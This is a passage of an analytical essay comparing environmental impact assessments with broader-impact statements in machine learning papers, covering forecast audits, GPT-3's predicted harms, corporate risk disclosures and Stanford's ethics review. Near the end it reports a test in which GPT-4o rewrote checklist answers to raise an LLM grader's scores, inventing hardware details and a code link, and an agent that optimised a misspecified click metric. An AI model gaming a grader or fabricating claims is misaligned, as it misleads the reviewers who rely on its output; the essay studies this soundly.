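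If Taylor was right about specialists and critics, the new limits could affect even projects that nobody would have taken to court. An engineer has less reason to listen to the agency's ecologist when a lawsuit is less likely to succeed. Designs might then change less often before publication, and researchers could not detect this by counting refusals or court cases. They could instead compare how projects evolved before and after the reforms, but it would be hard to tell which reform was responsible for any difference, because a court ruling, new agency procedures and two statutes all came within two years.

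## How accurate have the predictions been?

If an agency moves a road away from a wetland because of an assessment, the wetland benefits only if the ecologists correctly predicted the road's effects. Authorities also rely on predictions when they set conditions on a project, so a wrong prediction can lead to the wrong condition. Anyone could check these predictions once the project is built, but few people have. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a note from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, mentions only a handful of studies, whose results were mixed.

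### How an audit works

Paul Culhane audited a set of US impact statements and described the method in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), a volume of papers from a 1985 conference. One of his cases was Paint Creek Dam in Ohio, which the US Army Corps of Engineers completed in 1974.

1. Extract the forecasts. The auditor lists every passage in the final statement about a future effect. The Corps had predicted that in warm months the reservoir would separate into layers, with an upper layer 10 to 20 feet deep and no oxygen in the water at the bottom.
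2. Ask whether each forecast is testable. Ideally it gives a number in a suitable unit, and says who or what will feel the effect, when, how serious it will be and how likely it is. The Corps gave no probability, but a depth, a season and a lack of oxygen are enough to test.
3. Find monitoring data. The Corps had measured temperature and oxygen at different depths about once a month since 1975.
4. Compare. The bottom water did lose its oxygen, and the upper layer was usually nearer 10 feet deep than 20. Culhane rated the forecast "close", his best mark.
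5. Look for effects that nobody predicted. Culhane's team interviewed 120 people who knew the projects.

Auditing an impact statement's predictions is different from checking whether developers kept their promises, because a developer can meet every condition and still cause a harm that the statement ruled out. *Environmental auditing*, a study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, did both separately and also evaluated the assessment process as a whole.

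### Forecasts too vague to be wrong

Culhane's team drew 150 statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, then chose 29 that covered a range of projects, including dams, highways, housing and power stations. The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Only 24% of these gave a number, while 11% were forecasts of no impact and 65% described the effect in words alone. Only one forecast included a numerical probability.

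The team then looked for evidence on 239 impacts, including a few that the statements had missed or badly understated. Grouping Culhane's ratings gives this picture:

| Result | Impacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the forecast, or arguably so | 69 | 29% |
| Not shown to be wrong, in most cases because the forecast was vague | 85 | 36% |
| Doubtful or partly wrong, for example larger or smaller than predicted | 65 | 27% |
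| Clearly inconsistent with the forecast, or a harm the statement missed or understated | 20 | 8% |

Fewer than a third of the forecasts were clearly right, though few were clearly wrong. In 64 cases (27%), the forecast was vague and the outcome fell within its range. For example, the statement for a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota, said that local schools had "sufficient capacity" for the new pupils. Enrolment at the nearest school could have fallen or doubled without contradicting this forecast.

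For a housing development near a police firing range in Virginia, the federal housing department wrote that there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range." In April 1983, a group of military police hit several houses and gardens with a few dozen stray bullets.

Peter Duinker, another contributor to the same volume, argued in his title that forecasts are "Better Quantitative and Wrong than Qualitative and Untestable!" Culhane disagreed. He wrote that the remark about schools was valid and appropriate by any common-sense standard, and that Congress had not passed NEPA to supply auditors with tidy data. He is right that a school board could use the remark. But an agency that makes only untestable forecasts can't find out which of its methods work, and Culhane himself complained that agencies knew too little about their projects' results to improve their forecasts.

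His figures probably overstate the statements' accuracy, because he counted a forecast as inaccurate only when his team could show that it was, and the evidence was often thin. The team found adequate numerical data for 53% of the impacts and relied on interviews, documents or a simple yes or no for the rest. Only nine of the numerical data sets concerned plants or animals, although protecting nature was a main purpose of the law. Forecasts were also less accurate than average for controversial impacts, where the public most needs to trust them.

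Some forecasts failed for reasons that no environmental specialist could have controlled. The main economic argument for deepening a channel near Boston was that deeper tankers could use it. After the Corps deepened it, the number of deep ships fell from 30–50 a year to 15–25 because a power station that received many of them had closed.

A later British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), had more encouraging results. It examined 865 predictions from 28 projects. The researchers could not audit 377 of them (44%), mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or ambiguous, or the outcome depended on time. They judged 79% of the other 488 accurate or nearly accurate. The share of all 865 that were accurate or nearly accurate could therefore be anywhere from 44%, if every unchecked prediction was wrong, to 88%, if every one was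 right.

In both audits, assessors rarely overlooked an effect completely. The British researchers found six unpredicted impacts, and Culhane found three through interviews, only one of them harmful. According to EIANZ, assessors much more often predict the right effect but overestimate or underestimate it. Long statements make complete surprises less likely, though. The statements Culhane studied averaged 38 forecasts each, and a list that long will include most things that could happen.

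Assessors also tend to understate how uncertain their predictions are. EIANZ suggests that some don't fully recognise the uncertainty, while others want to appear confident and avoid being challenged. Wanting to avoid a challenge is understandable when opponents can sue over a statement, but understating uncertainty leaves the decision-maker unable to tell a well-supported forecast from a guess.

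### Birds and wind farms

A precise forecast can still be useless. In 1999 and 2000, before wind farms were built near Tarifa in southern Spain, observers spent 7,267 hours counting birds at 53 proposed sites. The area lies on one of the main migration routes between Europe and Africa. Consultants gave each site two risk scores. One combined the number of birds per hour, the share flying at rotor height, and the percentages of species that were endangered or known to collide with turbines. The other used the number of nests nearby and how close they were. Planners then sorted the sites into three risk levels and approved 20, most of them in the lowest.

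Ferrer, de Lucas and colleagues (2012), in *Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms*, compared these assessments with bird deaths at the 20 farms. Observers had searched under every turbine daily and found 596 dead birds, an average of 1.33 deaths per turbine per year, which was one of the highest rates ever reported. Neither risk score was related to the number of deaths. The number of birds counted per hour explained 0.04% of the variation in deaths between farms. Predictions for single species were slightly better. Counts of griffon vultures explained 14% of the variation in vulture deaths, but that could have been chance.

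The conclusion is limited because the researchers had no death counts for the 33 rejected sites. Planners had chosen the safer-looking sites, and a correlation is harder to find among sites with similar scores. Ferrer and colleagues reply that the approved and rejected sites had considerably overlapping numbers of vultures and kestrels, and that so many deaths at supposedly safe sites show that the method failed. With only 20 farms, the data don't rule out a moderate correlation of up to about 0.4. Still, one of the researchers worked for the consultancy that did the original surveys, and so had little reason to exaggerate the surveys' failure.

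The most likely explanation is that the assessors wrongly assumed that more birds would mean more deaths. Soaring birds follow air currents, which depend on the shape of the land, so a badly placed turbine can kill many birds even at a site that few birds cross. Deaths varied more between turbines on the same farm than between farms. The assessors couldn't have predicted the variation between turbines, because nobody had yet decided where each one would stand.

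### How harms become insignificant

Most statements end with a judgement about which effects are "significant", and decision-makers often weigh this judgement against the benefits. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examines how assessors reach it. The study covers 68 statements, most begun between 2012 and 2015, from British Columbia, California, the Mexican state of Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand.

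In every jurisdiction, assessors found few significant impacts. Developers may have already designed out the worst harms, as the earlier evidence on changes made before publication would suggest, or the assessors' methods may favour finding no significant impact. Singh and colleagues found support for the second explanation. Assessors overwhelmingly relied on their own professional judgement and explained little of their reasoning. They often assumed that a mitigation would work without giving evidence, and sometimes described it with phrases such as "where feasible" or "will attempt". In some cases, according to the British Ecological Society's *Environmental impact assessments around the world do not meet scientific standards*, it was unclear whether anyone would carry out the mitigation.

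Suppose a mine is likely to pollute a river. In the impact statement, the assessors call the pollution significant, propose a treatment pond "where feasible", assume the pond will work, and conclude that the remaining pollution is not significant. The minister who reads the conclusion sees no serious harm. If the pond fails, the assessors can say they predicted the pollution, even though they also dismissed it.

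An assessment can miss harm if it covers too short a period. Acid water, for example, can drain from a mine for many years after the mine closes. Singh and colleagues compared nine impact statements for mines with published records of this drainage and found that few covered a long enough period to be cautious.

Culhane found that agencies generally kept their promises about mitigation, and he rated 22 of the 35 he audited "close". But in many cases he was checking whether an agency had done what it promised, which doesn't show whether the mitigation worked. A developer can build a promised pond, for example, and the river can still be polluted. Singh and colleagues examined documents and didn't measure environmental outcomes, so they can't say how many of the mitigations failed.

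### Can anyone audit an AI impact statement?

None of the studies of AI impact statements described earlier checked whether the predicted harms occurred, so they provide no accuracy rate to compare with the rates for environmental statements.

Most of the statements would be hard to check for accuracy. In the sample that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, only about a tenth of authors indicated when an effect might occur. The current NeurIPS checklist doesn't help much, because authors can follow its guidance on impacts without saying when a harm might occur, how likely it is or how anyone could measure it. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) answers "yes" to the question about positive and negative impacts, with the justification that the documentation describes acceptable uses of the code, data and models. That may be useful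 to people who download the models, but it contains no forecast to check.

Monitoring data would also be hard to get. The Corps kept measuring oxygen in its reservoir because it ran the dam, but nobody has a similar duty to record what people do with a published method.

### What the GPT-3 team predicted

The longest impact statement of 2020 contains enough specific claims for a small audit. It appears in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put much more work into their statement than most authors did. They followed online forums where people discussed fraud, malware and misinformation, and asked professional analysts whether state-backed hackers were using language models. They also tested the model for bias. In one test, they gave it 388 occupations and recorded whether it was more likely to continue with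 a word for a man or a woman, and it favoured men for 83% of them.

| What they wrote in 2020 | How it turned out |
|---|---|
| Language models could help people produce misinformation, spam, phishing messages, fraudulent essays and similar text | Right |
| The threat from less skilled criminals was not immediate | Apparently right until about the end of 2022 |
| Language models might not yet be worth much investment for state-backed groups | Plausible in 2020, out of date by 2024 |
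| A person would still have to filter a disinformation bot's output, which would limit its scale | Less true by 2025 |
| Models would eventually become reliable and controllable enough to interest malicious users more | Right, but with no date |
| Bias in the model could entrench stereotypes and demean people | Bias confirmed, harm harder to measure |
| A trained model could be surprisingly efficient to run | Right for each use, but total use grew enormously |

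The general warning about misuse came true. In June 2025 the Guardian reported almost 7,000 proven cases of students cheating with AI at UK universities in the 2023–24 academic year. In February 2024 OpenAI said it had closed accounts linked to five state-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Some of these groups had used its models to write material for phishing, one of the activities on the 2020 list.

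The predictions about timing are harder to judge. In January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the security company Check Point reported that criminals on hacking forums had started to use it. Whether the threat in 2020 was "not immediate" depends on whether two and a half years counts as immediate, and a prediction that something will happen "eventually" can never be proved wrong. Culhane would probably have put both in his category for vague forecasts. The criminals Check Point described were mainly writing malicious software. Brown and colleagues did not include that in their examples of misuse, and mentioned writing code only as a benefit.

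Their point about filtering was more useful because they gave a reason. They said a bot that produced nonsense 1% of the time would still need a person to check its posts. A reader could infer that the danger would grow as models became more reliable. In April 2025, Anthropic described an influence operation that used its model Claude to write posts for more than 100 fake accounts and to decide when those accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts.

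Other researchers soon confirmed that GPT-3 was biased. Brown and colleagues had found that it used words such as "violent" and "terrorism" more often in connection with Islam than with other religions. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021), Abid, Farooqi and Zou asked GPT-3 to continue a sentence that began "Two Muslims walked into a", and 66 of 100 continuations were violent. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, also describes racial, gender and religious biases. These findings show that Brown's team measured its model well, but the team's prediction was about harm to people, and the findings don't show how much harm the bias did.

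Brown and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 could write 100 pages using about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or 4 watt-hours a page, and expected better methods to reduce the energy needed. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. The two figures are for different models and tasks, but they are consistent with the expected improvement. The team did not estimate total energy use once such models became popular. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and their consumption was projected to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI.

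### What the team left out

The statement omits several harms that later became important. The most surprising omission is accidental falsehood. Brown and colleagues discussed misinformation only as something people would produce on purpose. Less than a year later, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that GPT-3 could generate "factually inaccurate text". In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

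The GPT-3 team had most of what it needed to foresee this. It listed question answering among the model's benefits and reported elsewhere in the paper that the model sometimes contradicted itself. The 2020 NeurIPS template also suggested that authors discuss what would happen if their system failed.

The GPT-3 paper's statement doesn't mention privacy either. In December 2020, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that they could get GPT-2, the previous model, to reproduce people's names and contact details from its training data. Tom Brown and Ariel Herbert-Voss, who had also worked on the GPT-3 paper, were on that team. By September 2021, a group that had built a similar model for Korean discussed private information as a risk in its own statement, in *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* The group had a recent Korean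 example of the problem in Luda, a chatbot that had also given offensive answers about gender and race.

The Korean group also raised the difficulty of developing good AI without a great deal of expertise and data, another subject that Brown and colleagues had left out. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* made the related point that only a few rich organisations could afford to train a model like GPT-3. Outsiders may notice this problem more easily than a company that can afford the training.

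Brown and colleagues also did not discuss copyright, lost jobs, people's dependence on chatbots, or systems that do damage while acting on their own. They came close to the last of these in their section on technical limitations, where they wrote that useful assistants might be better thought of as "taking goal-directed actions" than as making predictions. They didn't return to the idea when they wrote about harm.

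Some of these omissions are more serious than others. Other researchers wrote about falsehood, privacy and the cost of training within 16 months, so a broader group of readers could probably have raised these problems in 2020. Dependence on chatbots was much harder to predict from a model that mostly continued passages of text. The team had also said it would concentrate on misuse and bias and discuss energy only briefly.

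### Why one case proves little

The GPT-3 statement shows what a well-resourced team could do, but it is little evidence of how the other 1,897 papers did. At least six GPT-3 authors worked on threats, bias, human evaluation or policy, whereas most authors in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey spent less than two hours on their statements.

Hindsight also makes the comparison unfair. GPT-3 is an obvious choice to audit because its successors became so important, and the list of omissions contains only harms we now know about. If the team had named all of them in 2020, it would presumably also have named many that never happened, and readers would not have known which to take seriously.

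The record is also incomplete, because much of the evidence on misuse comes from AI companies, which can report only the cases they detect and choose to publish. A warning can also look wrong because it led people to prevent the harm. If OpenAI had responded to its team's warning about phishing by blocking every attempt, an auditor would find no phishing and might mark the forecast wrong.

A fairer audit would draw statements at random from all 1,898. One group of readers would extract the forecasts and write down what would make each one right or wrong, without looking up what happened. A second group would then search for the outcomes and for any harms the statements did not mention.

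## Why do required statements turn into boilerplate?

Vague statements are common in both environmental assessment and machine learning, so individual writers' habits probably don't fully explain them. Writers also respond to possible consequences. Researchers may fear that an honest statement will hurt their paper's chances of acceptance, and agencies expect to have to defend their statements in court. Some rules include ready-made wording, and writers can easily copy wording that has been accepted before.

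### Honesty is risky and blandness is safe

Suppose a team has built a program that detects signs of depression from how people type. If the team writes that employers could use it to screen job applicants, a reviewer who hadn't thought of that may flag the paper. A statement that the program should be used responsibly gives the reviewer nothing to react to. Neither statement is likely to raise the paper's score, so the vaguer one is safer, even for authors who are concerned about such screening.

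In its checklist, reproduced in *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026), NeurIPS acknowledges that authors may worry that "complete honesty about limitations" will give reviewers grounds for rejection, and says that reviewers will be told not to penalise it. But this reassurance appears under the question about limitations, and the guidance on societal impact has none. Reviewers do get an instruction that covers both limitations and societal impact. ICML's 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, also tells them to reward authors for openness about negative impact.

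The NeurIPS checklist also warns authors that answering "no" when asked whether the abstract matches the results "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". It gives the same warning about reproducibility for papers with experiments. The question about societal impact has no such warning, so an author who is short of time has good reason to work on the other answers first.

In 2020, NeurIPS said it would not reject papers for poor impact statements, but it could still reject them on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought this invited confusion. A cautious author could conclude that a frank statement might be riskier than a weak one.

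The evidence that frank statements go unrewarded is stronger than the evidence that they are penalized. Most authors surveyed in 2020 believed that reviewers ignored the statements, but none of the studies described so far shows that a frank statement lowers a paper's score. A conference could test this by randomly assigning reviewers to read the same paper with either a frank statement or a bland one. Even if the scores were equal, authors who expected a penalty would still have had a reason to be vague.

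### Writing for a judge

US agencies have the opposite problem, because some people read their statements closely, looking for mistakes. If an agency leaves out an effect, an opponent can use the omission in court, but nobody is likely to sue over ten pages on an effect that hardly matters. A cautious agency therefore keeps adding material.

*Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013–2018)*, a 2020 report by the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, found that final statements averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. Its companion report that year, *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010–2018)*, found that agencies took an average of 4.5 years from announcing a statement to recording their decision, with a median of 3.5 years. A few extremely long statements and reviews raised the averages above the medians.

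Page limits did little to prevent this. The council's 1978 regulations set a normal limit of 150 pages for the main text, or 300 for unusually complex proposals, but an agency that exceeded it faced no real penalty. Congress put similar limits into law in 2023, but they exclude citations and appendices, so an agency can comply by moving its analysis into an appendix. A fair test of the new limits would count the appendices as well as the main text.

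These figures don't prove that lawsuits made the statements long, because large projects have many effects and several agencies may each ask for their own material. But the Supreme Court blamed litigation for the length of such statements in its 2025 decision on the Utah railway, whose impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages.

A statement hundreds of pages long may contain a lot of specific information about a river or a road, so it isn't necessarily boilerplate. But a reader may miss the one serious harm among many minor ones. Fear of a challenge can also make the wording vaguer, because a precise forecast is easier to attack than a cautious one.

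### Risk factors in company reports

Companies face a similar choice when they describe risks to investors. Since December 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required most listed companies to include a section on "risk factors" in their annual reports. Companies also have a legal reason to make this section long, because a 1995 law gives them more protection from lawsuits over a wrong forecast if the forecast came with meaningful warnings.

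Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* that the typical annual report roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013. Three topics, including risk factors, accounted for almost all of the growth.

The sections still contained some information. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), Campbell, Chen and colleagues found that riskier companies wrote more about risk and gave more space to the kinds of risk they were most exposed to. Investors appeared to use this information when pricing the shares.

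Specific risk sections were more useful. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how often companies mentioned particular names, places, dates and amounts in these sections. For example, "a single factory in Taiwan makes most of our chips" is more specific than "we depend on a small number of suppliers." The stock market reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk sections, and financial analysts seemed better able to judge those companies' risk. This is a correlation, and companies that write specifically about risk may also have more news to report.

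Companies' risk disclosures may have become less informative over time. *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) found that investors reacted to unexpected warnings about companies' access to finance before the 2008 financial crisis, but much less afterward. One explanation is that companies began to list risks whether or not they were likely, to protect themselves from lawsuits, and investors couldn't use warnings that every company gave to choose between them.

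However, fear of lawsuits doesn't always make disclosure worse. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) compared companies before and after the SEC rule. While disclosure was voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued described more risks, updated their wording more and wrote more readably than other companies. After disclosure became compulsory, the others improved, which narrowed the gap. A requirement can therefore improve disclosure by people who previously had little reason to make an effort.

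Required statements are also less likely to become boilerplate if somebody with authority reads them. The SEC sends letters to companies whose disclosures it finds inadequate. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) found in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* that after one company received a letter about its risk factors, others in its industry made their own sections more specific. Impact statements in machine learning papers have no comparable reader. Conference reviewers lose nothing by skipping them, unlike investors, who lose money if they misjudge a company's risks.

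### ICML's ready-made sentence

ICML gives authors boilerplate to use. Its paper template (ICML, 2025) has an "Impact Statement" section with instructions and two sentences of default text. Authors who use this text state that their paper's goal is to advance machine learning and that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". An author can complete the statement by deleting the instructions and keeping the default text.

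The organisers reason that many papers have only consequences that are already "well established when advancing the field", so a long discussion would add nothing. They encourage authors to consider whether their paper needs more, and warn that the statement will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper for ethics review.

The warning is a weak deterrent because most papers are never flagged, and ICML's ethics reviewers can't reject the ones that are. The reason also covers less than it seems to, because readers may already know that AI systems can be biased but still need to know whether a particular system is. ICML asks for more in several cases on its 2025 *Publication Ethics* page. For example, a paper on a hiring algorithm should acknowledge the risk of discrimination, and a paper that uses copyrighted data should address this in the impact statement itself. The default text would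 be wrong for those papers, but their authors decide whether to use it.

*A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, a 2024 post on a statistics blog, rightly describes the text of these statements as boilerplate. Readers also can't tell how much thought went into a statement, because a team that spent a week looking for harms and found none could submit the same two sentences as a team that spent no time looking.

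Nobody seems to have published a count of how many papers use ICML's default statement. Counting them would be easy, because accepted papers are public and the wording is distinctive. A search would need to include two versions, since ICML changed "none which" to "none of which" in its 2026 call for papers. The 10% opt-out rate at NeurIPS in 2020 isn't a good guide to how many papers use the default, because those authors had to write their own wording.

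ICML promised to publish the original submission of every paper accepted to its 2026 conference, alongside the final version, the reviews and the authors' replies. Researchers could use these records to see how often reviewers objected to the default text, and whether authors then replaced it.

### Copying wording that has worked before

Authors who have no official default wording can borrow from the instructions or from earlier papers. The NeurIPS checklist makes borrowing from the instructions especially easy because it prints the guidance directly under each answer. Responses to the checklist vary widely. The examples below illustrate this range, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common each kind of answer is.

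The papers include *MLE Agents* and four others. In *ModHiFi*, Kashyap, Murti and colleagues (2025) present a way to shrink a trained model or make it forget a category of images. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) is a theoretical paper about the technique behind many image generators. *ARA* (2026) is about software that assesses whether other researchers could reproduce a paper's results. In *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026) improve a statistical method for testing data as it arrives.

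| Paper | Does it discuss positive and negative impacts? | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| *Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* | Yes | The work is mostly theoretical and raises no societal or ethical concern |
| Kashyap and colleagues | No | The research is foundational and has no particular application |
| *ARA* | Yes | Automated checks could help overworked reviewers, but could also affect the social contract of peer review |
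| Xu and colleagues | No | The introduction mentions a benefit, but the paper does not address negative impacts |
| Li and colleagues | No | The paper discusses benefits but gives no comparably concrete discussion of several named risks |

The clearest sign of copying is in the second row. Kashyap and colleagues describe their work as "foundational research and not tied to any particular applications". The same phrase, without "any", appears in the guidance below their answer, which explains that many papers will be of this kind and that authors should point out any direct path to harm.

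Yet the same paper presents its method as useful for efficiency, privacy and safety, and one of its results would matter to anyone who used it for those purposes. In one test on an older type of network, making the model forget one category of images reduced its accuracy on the others from 93.5% to 77.9%. The loss was much smaller on another network, so the harm depends on which model is edited. Under the checklist, authors should consider harm from a technology that gives wrong results when used as intended, and this loss of accuracy would have been a good example.

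Counting "yes" answers would be misleading, as the first row shows. That paper includes a section on broader impact, but the section apparently reports no harm. *ARA* gives a far more informative answer, one that could only come from a paper about peer review.

Li and colleagues give the strangest answer. They write that their paper does not yet discuss risks as concretely as benefits. They work at Meta, where they built AI agents that propose changes to a search ranking system, write the code, train the new version and decide whether to keep it. The ranking system handles over a billion requests a day. The risks they name in their answer are "reward misspecification, adaptive overfitting, unsafe model changes", the use of more computing power, and uneven effects on different users. Reward misspecification means giving an AI system a goal that differs from what its designers want. Adaptive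 overfitting means tuning a system so often against the same test that its scores stop reflecting real performance.

This list is more specific than most of the impact statements from 2020, so the team clearly could name risks. It also had evidence about some of them:

- An early version of the agents pursued a measure of clicks that gave too much weight to searches with easily predicted results. Improvements on this measure did not reliably carry over to real users, which is a case of reward misspecification.
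- The main experiment used about 360,000 hours of computing on specialised chips in 31 days.
- The new ranking system increased searches by 0.23% but made results slower to appear. The authors note that an agent pursuing quality alone won't reveal such trade-offs.

The team reported all of this elsewhere in the paper, but the section on broader impact is about engineers' new role, who deserves credit for the agents' work, and how to verify results. A few paragraphs could have connected the evidence to the risks. Authors who answer "no" on the checklist are asked to explain why, but the team only described what was missing. Answering "no" truthfully is still better than claiming "yes" falsely, because readers then know where to look. But it also shows that authors can meet the requirement by naming the risks they haven't discussed.

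Barnett and colleagues warn authors against repeating a conference's guidelines and argue that long checklists make ethics look like bureaucracy. They want conferences to show authors excellent statements from earlier years instead. That could improve the quality of statements, but authors may copy even good examples. Showing several very different examples is probably the best protection against copying.

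### The 2024 trial of an AI assistant

A language model can also produce boilerplate or help authors disguise it. In the 2024 NeurIPS trial by Goldberg and colleagues, GPT-4 scored authors' checklist answers and commented on them. Authors took part voluntarily, and reviewers never saw the results. The team received 234 submissions of 184 different papers.

Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% said it was useful and 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. The share who found it useful was about 20 percentage points lower than the share who had expected to. These results may be too favourable, because the participants had volunteered and most of them skipped the second survey.

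Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 were about excessive strictness. In one case, the assistant mistook a thought experiment for a real one and asked for details of how it was done. The assistant also produced boilerplate. For each question, its most common type of comment was general advice on improving the answer.

The assistant's scores were least consistent on ethics. Goldberg and colleagues ran it several times on the same papers. For 14 of the 15 questions, scores varied less between runs on the same paper than between different papers. On the question about whether the research followed the NeurIPS code of ethics, they varied about as much between runs as between papers.

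Thirty-five survey responses described planned changes. The most common change was adding detail or section references to the checklist justifications, followed by adding information about experiments, data or computing. None of the main themes concerned societal impact.

The team also tested whether authors could game the assistant. It gave another language model, GPT-4o, the original answers and the assistant's comments, and prompted it to rewrite the justifications without changing the paper. After three attempts, average scores had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications contained fabrications, such as a description of the hardware used in an experiment and a web address for code, and the assistant gave these answers full marks.

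Goldberg and colleagues designed the assistant to help authors, and this test used it in a way they advised against. But the test shows that if a conference used a similar system to enforce its rules without human checks, authors could probably satisfy it by submitting more persuasive text about the same research. The test used models from 2024. Newer ones might catch more fabrications, but they can also write more convincing ones.

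### Statements written by machines

Much less is known about how often authors now use AI to write the statements. ICML lets authors use it for writing as long as they take responsibility for the content. NeurIPS asks authors to declare in its checklist any language models that were an important part of their methods, but not those they used only for writing or editing. So an author could have a model write the whole answer about societal impact without telling anyone.

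Goldberg and colleagues cite an estimate that by January 2024, authors had used language models to substantially alter 17.5% of computer science abstracts. The figure is old and doesn't cover impact statements, but authors may be more willing to have a model write a statement than an abstract because they expect fewer people to read the statement.

Language models could make boilerplate harder to recognise. Until recently, a passage linking a particular method to a specific harm was fairly good evidence that an author had spent some time on it. A language model can now produce such a passage from the paper in seconds, so a statement could be specific to its paper even if the authors had never read the statement. The harm might still be real and the warning useful to others, but the specificity would no longer be evidence that the requirement had made the authors think.

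### When there is little to say

Standard wording can be reasonable, because some papers have no consequences worth a paragraph. Xu and colleagues' statistical method could help researchers avoid false discoveries, and any harm from it would be remote. They admit in one line that they didn't discuss negative impacts, which misleads nobody. If a conference had required them to name a harm, they would probably have had to invent one.

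Boilerplate saves considerable time. Even one hour spent on the statement for each of the 9,400 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2020 would have added up to about five years of full-time work. Reviewers also have limited attention, and a thousand obligatory paragraphs about remote harms would make the few important statements harder to find.

Authors in 2020 wrote more in some fields where the consequences were easier to see. Ashurst and colleagues found that statements averaged 265 words in papers on health and 255 in computational biology, more than twice the average for theory. A default sentence can make this difference even clearer. If authors with nothing to add use it, readers can skip those statements and concentrate on the others. The SEC adopted a similar idea in 2020, when it told companies to put risks that apply to any business under a separate heading at the end of the risk section.

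This defence works only if the right papers use the default. US environmental agencies also exempt most projects, but they decide in advance which kinds qualify. ICML leaves the decision to each author, who benefits from giving the quickest answer. The defence is convincing for a paper like the one by Xu and colleagues, but much weaker for the one by Li and colleagues, whose agents had already changed a very widely used search system.

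## Does it help to ask earlier and to give researchers more support?

Researchers often write an impact statement when the paper is finished and the deadline is close. In 2020, the year NeurIPS introduced its requirement, Stanford University began asking some researchers about possible harms before they received funding for a project, and had a panel of colleagues discuss those harms with them. Other groups have tried longer templates and software that suggests harms an author may have missed. All of these seem more likely to change research than a paragraph written at the end of a project, but much of the evidence for them is participants' opinions.

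### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The Ethics and Society Review deals with risks to society, which institutional review boards ignore. It gets its leverage from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which does not release a grant until the review is over. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the process:

1. Researchers submit a statement with their grant proposal, usually a page or more. They describe risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to other parts of the world. They then say what people in their field should do about these risks and how their own design will do it.
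2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one who knows the field and one from another discipline. The first panel had professors of medicine, philosophy, history, computer science and five other subjects. They write comments and score their concern from one to five, but the researchers never see the score.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some projects and asks other teams to respond.
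5. Those teams reply in writing or at a meeting, for as many rounds as it takes. The panel's chairs handle the exchange, and the first comments are anonymous, so that colleagues don't have to criticise each other openly.
6. The panel recommends for or against funding, and HAI makes the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 grants. It asked for further responses from all six teams with large grants and from ten of the 35 with smaller "seed" grants. Three of those ten went through several rounds. The panel eventually supported every project, although at least one member had wanted to block several. As with environmental assessment, the lack of refusals is hard to interpret. Bernstein and colleagues regard refusal as a last resort, and they describe the projects as having appropriate plans for mitigation, not as free of risk.

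### Why the panel began to require mitigations

In early statements, researchers named possible harms and then argued that they were unlikely. Grant applicants have a reason to do this, since they might lose the grant if they leave a serious risk unanswered, and the easiest answer is that it won't happen. The organisers therefore added the second half of the statement, in which applicants must commit to mitigations. Few NeurIPS authors made such commitments voluntarily in 2021.

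Many applicants also wrote about risks to research participants instead of risks to the people who would later be affected by the technology. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* about the review, David Magnus, one of the founders, describes a team developing wearable robots. The team had thought carefully about the safety of its research participants, but not about privacy once people wore the robots outside the laboratory. In the first year, 14 of the 35 seed-grant statements raised matters that belonged to an institutional review board. The panel made the same mistake in its comments on six proposals.

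### Promises about a tutoring system

One of the large grants went to six professors of computer science, education and psychology who wanted to build AI tutors and test them online and in schools. The panel asked them three questions:

- Would schools use the tutors to replace teachers? The team had written that its tools would help teachers do more, and the panel wanted to know what in the design would ensure this. The researchers cited evidence that AI was least likely to displace teachers, and promised to design the system for a classroom with a teacher in the room.
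- Would the data represent different kinds of students? The team put a specialist in inclusive education in charge of this and promised to test the system with diverse groups.
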